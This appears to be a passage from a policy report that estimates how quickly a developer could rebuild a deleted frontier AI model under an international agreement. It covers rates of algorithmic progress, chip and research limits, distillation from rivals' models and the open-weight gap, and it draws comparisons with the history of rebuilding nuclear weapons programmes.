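"Algorithmic progress" can mean frontier progress, which is how much better the best models become for a given amount of compute, or catch-up progress, which is how much the compute needed to match an existing model falls each year. Model M's developer only has to match a model that has already existed, so its reconstitution time depends on the rate of catch-up progress. Catch-up progress is probably faster than frontier progress because followers know that the goal is reachable, can often read how others reached it, and may be able to train on the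 answers of stronger models.

### Estimates of the yearly fall

The best-known estimate is about 3× a year, meaning that each year the same result takes a third of the compute. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores at predicting standard test texts. They fitted a formula in which a model's error shrinks with its size, the amount of text it trained on and its date. The date term measures the contribution of better methods. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly five to 14 months.

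This estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Its formula also treats every laboratory as having equally good methods at any date, a doubtful assumption that Anson Ho, its first author, acknowledged in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. Updated data have also widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

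Newer estimates measure ability with benchmarks (sets of test questions) instead of text prediction. Each benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly every question correctly. To compare models over a longer period, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty. Its main method estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls about 6× a year. A more direct comparison of models with similar ability gives about 10×, but individual results range from 2× to 400×.

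Aaron Scher of MIRI relied mainly on direct comparison in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 into bands of ability and, for each band, fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach that band. The weighted average across bands is nearly 60× a year, and the median is 16×. After considering other evidence, Scher expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

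Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result was mainly due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average dropped to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that the original claim had been wrong.

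The episode still exposed a weakness in the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3, fell in the same band and had probably used far less compute. The line through that band falls by about 30,000× a year, and nobody progressed that fast during that week. The line mostly reflects one company training less efficiently than another.

Shah's other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data over time, so newer models look more capable than they are. Many newer models also reason at length, which moves some of the cost from training to use. Scher accepted the first two points as limitations, but regards reasoning as a real improvement in method and argues that the extra running cost is usually small for someone intent on doing harm.

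By the end of the exchange, Shah and Scher nearly agreed. Shah accepted that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. Each forecast the least compute a model would need by September 2026 to match one that had taken 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. Shah forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13× less, and Scher forecast 1.9 × 10²³, or 20× less. Shah added that even this comparison would tend to overstate true catch-up progress.

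Estimates from 2026 still disagree. In the newsletter, Anson Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, was 10× a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list figures of 3×, 3.5× and 10× and use 3× in their own calculation. They attribute the spread partly to poor data, since companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into 2.5×. The main one tracks the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. Researchers can infer this from the falling prices of open-weight models after allowing for cheaper hardware, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) does. Reducing the compute needed to run a model does not shorten its training, so Tadepalli's figure is only loosely relevant to Model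 M.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× (original data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | Mostly pre-training | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025 | Matching existing models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60×, with 20× expected | 2× to 200× |
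| Epoch AI newsletter, 2026 | All training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly running a model, pooled with training | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

The 3× figure is probably too low for a recent model because it leaves out post-training, and the 60× figure is probably too high because it depends on a few noisy bands. A figure between 3× and 20× seems reasonable for the first year after a deletion.

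Rates near the top of that range cannot last for many years. Anson Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would imply a millionfold saving between two models whose designs are not very different. The rebuilding of GPT-2 also suggests a slower rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, attributes about a sixfold saving over seven years to cheaper hardware and roughly 100-fold to everything else. The 100-fold saving works out to only 1.9× a year, though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The rate is similar if chips account for a twelvefold saving, as in the earlier comparison.

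### Better data and larger runs

How fast the compute for Model M would fall depends on where the savings come from, because a rebuilding developer can use only some of them.

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data, as Beren Millidge argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now train on text that they have filtered heavily, bought from experts or generated with other models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea at small scale by comparing two changes. One updated the model recipe from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The other replaced the nine billion tokens (word fragments) of web text behind GPT-2 with a much larger modern collection, filtered with a trained classifier. The data accounted for most of the improvement, but Patel and Han call it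 naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered.

A developer that deletes its weights normally keeps its data and can keep improving it. It can also download public datasets that other people improve, but not the private material that its competitors buy from experts. Its savings from data will therefore be smaller than those of the industry as a whole, unless it can train on its competitors' models.

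Other savings appear only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets, they estimate a saving of 352×. The smaller improvements since 2017 that they tested gave about the same saving at every size, and less than 10× in total.

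They conclude that two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the Transformer, and a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Both save more compute as training runs get larger, so some of the progress measured after 2017 came from an earlier discovery saving more compute as companies spent more on training.

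Model M's developer already uses the Transformer and the corrected balance, so the fair baseline for Model M is its own recipe. Gundlach and colleagues found that the same series of modern models improves by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Measured against Model M's recipe, the gains in core methods may be slow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts them at less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, once the Transformer and the right settings are in place. Its author admits to having no experience of training language models, but the estimate draws mainly on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

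There are good reasons not to rely on the slow figure alone. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying them to the models of 2023 means extrapolating by four or five orders of magnitude, and Model M is larger still. They also leave out post-training. Scher's comparison avoids the baseline problem, because it covers recent models whose developers had the Transformer from the start, and it still finds large savings.

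The two sets of results are compatible if most recent savings came from data, post-training and learning from other models. An actor that can use all three might see the compute needed for Model M fall by 10× or more in a year, while one that an agreement has cut off from other people's models and data might see it fall by 3× or less.

### What a fixed chip limit is worth

The calculations in this part are illustrative arithmetic for the invented Model M, and none of the sources above published them. They assume that the compute for an equally capable model falls by the same factor r every year, and that the developer can use each improvement as soon as it appears. They also assume that its chips get no faster and that it needs no new experiments. After t years the final run takes

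C(t) = C₀ ÷ rᵗ

where C₀ is the original 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On a fixed number of chips, the length of the run shrinks by the same factor.

If an agreement limits Model M's developer to 10,000 chips, a run that starts on the day of the deletion takes 965 days. The table shows how long the run takes if it starts later, and the lower chip limit inspectors would have to set to keep it at 965 days.

| Start after | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
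|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 965 days (10,000 chips) | 965 days (10,000 chips) | 965 days (10,000 chips) |
| 1 year | 322 days (3,333 chips) | 96 days (1,000 chips) | 48 days (500 chips) |
| 2 years | 107 days (1,111 chips) | 10 days (100 chips) | 2 days (25 chips) |

After just one year of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, the delay from a limit falls from more than two and a half years to less than one. At 20× a year, it falls to seven weeks, which is less than the 60 days assumed for post-training and testing. The bottom right of the table is not a forecast, since progress of 20× a year is unlikely to last and a model this large may not train on 25 chips.

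Lowering the limit every year keeps the time constant, but each reduction is harder than the last. Barnett points out that thresholds would have to fall along with the compute requirement, and that limits on compute would stop working if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. Long before that, a limit of 500 chips would restrict universities and ordinary companies that have no interest in Model M. An agreement would also need a way to set each new limit, and negotiators who disagree about whether r is 3 or 20 would disagree about whether next year's limit should be 3,333 chips or 500.

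The work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium doesn't change over time. Better centrifuges do it faster, but the Iran deal restricted Iran to its oldest type, the IR-1, so a limit of 5,060 allowed about as much enrichment in 2019 as in 2016. If the work had fallen by a factor of three each year, as the compute needed for a language model of a given ability seems to, a breakout time of 12 months would have become four months after a year. To keep it at 12 months, Iran would have had to cut its centrifuges to about 1,690 after one year, 560 after two, and fewer than one by the tenth.

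### When waiting beats starting

On 10,000 chips and with a fall of 3× a year, Model M's developer would finish about nine months sooner by waiting than by starting at once. The same reasoning works at any rate. A developer that waits t years and then trains finishes after

t + T ÷ rᵗ years

where T is the length of the run if it started today. Waiting longer shortens the run, but with diminishing returns. The total is smallest when rᵗ equals T × ln r, and the earliest possible finish is then

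(1 + ln(T × ln r)) ÷ ln r years

This applies only if T × ln r is greater than 1. Otherwise the developer does best to start immediately. With 10,000 chips, T is 2.64 years.

| Fall per year | Start at once | Best wait | Run after waiting | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 965 days | 354 days | 332 days | day 686 (1.9 years) |
| 10× | 965 days | 286 days | 159 days | day 445 (1.2 years) |
| 20× | 965 days | 252 days | 122 days | day 374 (1.0 year) |

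Post-training and testing add 60 days to every finish time. If Model M's developer still has all 100,000 of its chips, the training time T is only 0.26 years, and waiting leads to an earlier finish only if the compute needed falls by a factor of more than about 44 a year. So a developer that keeps its data centres should start immediately, and one that has lost most of them should usually wait.

Further cuts in chips also add much less delay when a developer can wait for better algorithms. Cutting the limit from 10,000 chips to 1,000 makes an immediate run ten times as long, about 26 years. But a developer that starts at the best moment is delayed by only ln 10 ÷ ln r years, which is 2.1 years at 3× and nine months at 20×. Every further tenfold cut adds the same amount again. The delay from a fixed limit therefore grows with the logarithm of the cut, while the loss to everyone who wanted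 those chips for something else probably grows much faster.

The best wait also makes inspection harder, because the developer does nothing during it that breaks the agreement. In the 3× case, the developer can spend the first 354 days reading published papers, and inspectors can detect only the 332-day run that follows. Cutting the developer's chips lengthens the wait but not the run, which takes 1 ÷ ln r years however few chips it has. A strict limit can therefore produce a long reconstitution time in which other governments have a chance to notice a violation only during the final run.

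The assumptions favour the developer in some respects. A real developer would not know next year's rate of progress, so it might wait too long or start too early. The experiments it needed to learn new methods would also use some of the same scarce chips. But it would not have to choose between training and waiting, because it could collect better data in the meantime, or begin a run and abandon it if a much better method appeared.

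### Restricting research as well

If nobody discovered better methods, r would be 1 and Model M's run would still take 965 days on 10,000 chips for as long as the limit lasted. Restrictions could keep the run long without stopping progress entirely. If they held r to 1.3, the run would take 742 days after one year, compared with 322 days if r were 3, and the developer would not finish sooner by waiting to start.

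Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to hold back development for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues include a ban on such research in their MIRI draft, though they concede that such bans are "controversial and normally a bad idea". Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that a hard cap on the size of training runs would slow progress considerably even without a research ban, because if the big compute savings appear only in big runs, the cap limits those savings too. Using projections by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that the compute needed for a given result halved about every seven months from 2017 to 2025, but would have halved only every 13 months or so if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The slower rate is about 1.9× a year, and nearly all of it came from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

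*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that capping compute would stop algorithmic progress. It lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each. Researchers could still have developed half of them under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or under a cap of eight H100s.

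The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett counts improvements and Gundlach and colleagues measure their size. Under a cap, researchers could still find half the ideas but miss the one or two that matter most. Researchers with small budgets may also misjudge the ideas they do find. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method with large savings at scale can look unremarkable in a small test, and Anson Ho cites an OpenAI researcher who helped to train GPT-4.5 and had seen many ideas do well in small tests and fail in large ones. However, the evidence for a self-enforcing cap comes from pre-training, while many of the most recent gains come from post-training. Forethought suspects that the value of post-training methods also grows with scale but says there is no conclusive evidence.

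A cap on training runs is also a poor way to slow research if the cap keeps rising. Forethought expects research restrictions to work badly in a plan that lets runs grow, as Plan A does, because bigger runs make good methods easier to recognise.

The arithmetic above leaves out another benefit of restricting research. The waiting developer relies on algorithmic improvements that other people make and publish. If publication stops, it has to find them itself, with its own staff and the same 10,000 chips it needs for the final run. Whether it could do so quickly depends partly on how much of the research AI systems could do.

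Enforcing a ban on new algorithms would be much harder than counting chips. Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, but some could move to countries that refuse to take part. Governments may refuse to open their classified AI programmes to inspectors, as they may with military data centres, so a state with no secret programme would struggle to prove it. If Millidge is right, the ban would also miss the main source of compute savings, which is better training data. Paying experts to write good training examples and filtering web pages more carefully would look like ordinary business, because permitted models need both.

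The date when research limits begin also matters, because nobody can withdraw a method that is already public. If governments limited chips on the day of the deletion but took another year to agree on research limits, the compute needed for Model M would have fallen by 3× or more by then. Even a perfect ban on research from that point would keep the run at 322 days at most, instead of 965.

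## Distillation and models that others still hold

Limits on chips and research slow a developer that has to rebuild by itself. But if other companies still have strong models, the developer can train a new model on those models' answers, or wait until someone publishes a model as good as the one it deleted.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer starts with a base model, either its own or an open-weight one, and collects many tasks, such as programming problems. It sends these to the teacher, whose replies contain worked solutions, often with the reasoning written out. The developer throws away replies that fail a check, such as programs that do not run, and trains the student to predict the remaining ones word by word.

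A developer that can run the teacher on its own chips gets more out of each word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training can shrink the gap between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, q:

gap = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) ÷ q(w))

The sum runs over every possible next word w, and the gap is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models rarely reveal all of these probabilities, so outsiders usually have to use the text instead.

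Distillation saves mainly on trial and error. Without a teacher, developers improve a model's reasoning largely by letting it attempt each problem many times and rewarding the attempts that work. On hard problems most attempts fail, and the developer pays for all of them. A student model is trained on solutions that somebody else has already paid to find. The student's developer also buys fewer examples from experts, and may get some of a rival's private data for free because a teacher can reproduce parts of its training material, as *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports.

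Distillation takes little compute. Suppose a developer collects 16 million replies of 2,000 tokens each and trains a student with a trillion weights on them once. By the usual rule of about six FLOP per weight per token, that takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Model M's 100,000 chips would finish in under an hour, and 10,000 chips in about nine. Real post-training takes much longer because developers repeat it with variations, but a cap on compute would still hardly restrain distillation. This run uses about twice the compute that the MIRI draft would allow for post-training an existing model, and a run with half as many replies would fit under the limit.

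### How close the student comes

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers nearly as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had closed little of the gap on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style.

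Those students learned mainly from finished answers. Newer experiments also use the teacher's reasoning, which makes a large difference on easy problems. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a student with three billion weights solved 0.8 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems before training and 3.4 per cent after training on questions with bare answers. After training on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it solved between 52 and 55 per cent. The starting score looks too low for a model of that size. The student may have been formatting its answers badly, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of distillation. On harder competition problems, the student solved 11 per cent after training on bare answers and only 12 to 16 per cent after training on reasoning.

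Small students have a limit that better teaching does not remove. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested students that write their own attempts and learn from the teacher's corrections. On school arithmetic, students of every size came close to the teacher when given many tries. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam, students with 1.7 billion weights or fewer got at most a tenth of the teacher's score on a single try when reasoning at length. In all 27 comparisons, the trained student succeeded less often with one attempt than the same student had with many attempts before training. Distillation seems mostly to have made these students reliable at things they could already do now and then.

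*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) points to size as the cause. A student with 1.7 billion weights stayed well below its teacher however the researchers varied the amount of data, the mixture or the length of training, but a student with four billion passed the teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gave students the opening of a worked solution and measured how often they could finish it. The average completion rate rose from 71 per cent at 0.6 billion weights to 92 per cent at four billion.

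On a narrow task, even a fairly small student model can recover most of its teachers' performance. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) combined five leading closed models to predict which sentences in a document readers pay attention to, then trained a student with eight billion weights on their combined scores for 10,000 documents. The student kept about 90 per cent of the group's advantage and matched the best single model in the group. A student with 150 million weights kept 63 per cent. If an agreement targets one dangerous ability, a developer might therefore regain that ability with a model far smaller than the one it deleted.

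Distillation can give a student the same capability as its teacher without making it the same model. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites studies in which students as accurate as their teachers often disagreed with them, or lost the teachers' patterns of reasoning.

All these students are hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model. Model M's developer could train a student as large as Model M, so the limits these students hit are less of a problem for it than for hobbyists. Nobody has published a controlled experiment at that size, and the nearest evidence comes from accusations between companies.

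### What laboratories and governments allege

OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was training its next model on the outputs of American models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In September it accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of doing the same on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Google has described one campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

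Anthropic alleges far larger numbers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its queries to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those counts.

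| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The US government has made the same charge. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said that six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation campaigns "form the core" of the companies' development strategy.

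*U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". The ministry also said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, but objects to rivals using Claude without permission. In June, Alibaba did not answer the Global Times's request for comment on an earlier accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, who said the claims were meant to hold China back. Tian formerly ran a research institute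 at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list in September.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and supports export controls on chips, and outsiders can't check its logs. But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), drawing on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents, also found Chinese organisations using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The practice is fairly clearly widespread, but how much it achieves is much less certain.

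Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the companies collected. It says a student could also become more useful for dangerous biology or hacking even when the teacher's replies contained little about either. It published no scores. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the copies do not reach the full ability of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The administration has also claimed that Moonshot distilled its Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable, TechRadar reports. Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, credits K3 to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training tools. In a rare case of restraint, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers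 from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

### The ceiling on reconstitution time

If the aim is equal capability, a developer's reconstitution time cannot be longer than the time until somebody else's equally good model is available to it:

T ≤ min(T_own, T_other)

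T_own is the time to rebuild the capability alone, and T_other is the time to wait for the other model and download it. For most developers, T_other depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months on its own capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

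These figures may be too low, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. The gap is also wider in hacking, one of the abilities that the parties to an agreement would most want to remove. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

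It is uncertain whether the general gap is still closing. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it shrank from almost ten months in late 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. But Epoch AI's current average of four months is longer than its earlier estimate of three.

Suppose Model M was brand new and the best model on sale when its developer deleted it, and rivals kept their models. At Raschka's gap, anyone could download an equally good model after about 93 days, so Model M's reconstitution time falls from 156 days to at most 93. If the developer decides to rebuild a year after the deletion, it needs only an afternoon, because an equally good model is already available to download. For hacking ability, the gap is six to seven months, which is longer than the 156 days the developer needs to rebuild by itself, so downloadable models don't shorten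 the time unless the developer has also lost chips or records.

The developer might not wait 93 days. It could take the best open-weight model available on the day of the deletion and train it on replies from a rival's model. If that brought it up to Model M's level, the 60 days assumed for post-training and testing would be enough. The trained model would only have to match Model M, and the rival's model may be better than Model M by then.

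Rivals can obstruct distillation. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent. But a distiller can switch to another model. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on copying Claude Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their protections weaker. The time a developer needs to regain a capability it gave up therefore depends on the least protected model that is good enough to distil from.

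The upper limit on reconstitution time is higher for a model that was never on sale. Published gaps measure the distance to public models, and an unreleased model may be months ahead of those. Nobody outside the company has its outputs to train on, either. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use.

If the actor is a state rather than a company, one laboratory giving up its model may achieve nothing, because the state still has the capability as long as another leading laboratory in the country keeps an equally capable model.

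### Giving up together

Suppose instead that every leading developer deletes its models above an agreed level. Nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so no participant falls below the capability of the best of these. If Model M was no better than that open-weight model, deleting it gave up no capability. If it was three months ahead, its developer has three months of progress to recover, with no stronger model left to learn from.

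A laboratory that deleted a model would still have the model's old replies. A service that answers 10 million questions a day stores 151 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, in about two weeks. An agreement would have to cover these records as well as the weights. Copies could also survive outside the laboratories. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

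If the makers of open-weight models don't join, they can keep improving, but probably more slowly without teacher models ahead of them. In Gan's example, catching up took twice as long as the raw lead, and at that ratio 93 days would become 186. If the open-weight developers also stop, the ceiling disappears and Model M's developer has only its own resources.

The table combines these ceilings with the earlier estimates for Model M. All the figures are upper limits, because starting from an open-weight model or from stored replies could shorten any of them. The last column also assumes that training methods do not improve.

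| What the developer lost besides the weights | Gives up alone | Gives up alone, hacking ability only | All closed developers give up, open-weight ones carry on | Everyone stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 days | 156 days | 156 days | 156 days |
| All its chips, and it can buy replacements | 93 days | about 200 days | 186 days | 336 days |
| Nine-tenths of its chips, and it can't replace them | 93 days | about 200 days | 186 days | 2.8 years |
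| Records and nine-tenths of its chips, with no replacements | 93 days | about 200 days | 186 days | 27 years |

If only one developer gives up the capability, surrendering its chips and records too does not lengthen its wait to regain general ability, which is 93 days in every row. Surrendering them lengthens the wait only when other developers do the same.

The floor also rises while governments negotiate. At the current gaps, an open-weight model will match Model M within about three to seven months of Model M's release, and after that even a joint surrender cannot remove Model M's abilities. Negotiators who want to remove them have until then to reach an agreement, unless the makers of open-weight models first agree to hold back their releases.

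## The people who know how, and the AI systems that help them

The reconstitution times for Model M assume that its developer still employs the people who built it. A new team with the same files and chips would first have to learn how to use them. How long that takes depends on how much of the old team's know-how is recorded in the files.

People don't write down everything they know. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what they have not put into words and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. Newcomers have to learn it from someone who has it or work it out again for themselves.

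### Forgetting how to build a bomb

In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge and the designers die without training successors, a later government would have to repeat much of the original work, even with all the records. MacKenzie gives the full evidence in *Knowing Machines*.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, needed far more people than its founders expected. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans called for 43 staff, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some were purifying plutonium, but many were solving practical problems that the physicists had underestimated, such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

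In the late 1980s American nuclear weapon designers still relied on judgement. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even the best computer programs left out major pieces of the physics. A new designer took about five years to become useful, and the country had perhaps 50 to 70 good ones. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up.

Other countries took longer than the Americans to build a first bomb, even when they set out to copy the American one.

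| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | none |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | a detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no known design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | general Soviet training, and scraps of data on implosion |

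Britain had the most help, with more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory to avoid repeating the work there. They could list the bomb's components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. They never found a way to stop the shaped explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. By 1952 the weapons work employed more than 1,000 people, not counting industrial workers.

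These times are weak evidence about design skill alone, because every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium. MacKenzie accepts this and declines to say how many months or years a design takes. Many of the designers also opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress how much they learned from tests. All the well-documented first tests outside the United States worked, which is hard to explain if design skill is as local as a strong version of the theory implies.

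Governments can now buy much of the equipment that Los Alamos had to invent. Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and a press for shaping explosives, but it lacked skilled staff. By 1991, after some 15 years, it had at least five bomb designs, none of them practical. But Mackenzie and Spinardi conceded in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

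### The Nth Country Experiment

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California had already tested how far people could get with published knowledge. In 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb of military value using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Supervisors communicated with the team only in writing, so that their facial expressions could not give anything away.

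The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records. After about three person-years of work, the team finished a design for a plutonium implosion bomb that was too big for a missile but would fit on an aircraft or a truck. James Frank, the weapons designer who oversaw the experiment, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

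Unlike the Los Alamos scientists, the team knew from the start that a bomb was possible. It also had 20 years of published physics and the laboratory's computers. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, since the team's members were in the top quarter of new American doctorates. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Livermore reviewers also found that the laboratory's own programs gave different results from some of the team's calculations, but censors have removed the details.

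Nobody built the device. The team assumed that its imaginary country already had explosives plants and workshops, a $60 million plutonium complex and several hundred staff to run it. So the experiment ended at the stage where Britain's difficulties with crucibles and moulds began. Together, the two cases suggest that a few able people can work out a design from books, but that building it takes a large organisation and several years.

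MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process without stopping it. After a long enough gap, rebuilding an arsenal might take so much effort that other countries would notice in time. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) builds on this idea and describes lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

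### How much of AI training is tacit

Rebuilding an AI model takes much less of the hands-on work that delayed Britain's bomb project, because the model is a file and much of the process of making it is software. A developer that has kept its training code can run it again without a machinist or a chemist. Bomb designers also relied on judgement because full tests were rare and destroyed nearby instruments, whereas AI researchers can train a small model in an afternoon and measure almost everything about it.

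Even so, some of the skill is surely tacit. During a training run on 100,000 chips, engineers have to tell a failing chip from a software error or a harmless blip, and every day they spend deciding delays the run. Researchers have to guess which results from small experiments will hold in a large model. In post-training, staff decide which answers count as good, and two teams with the same written guidelines could easily produce different assistants.

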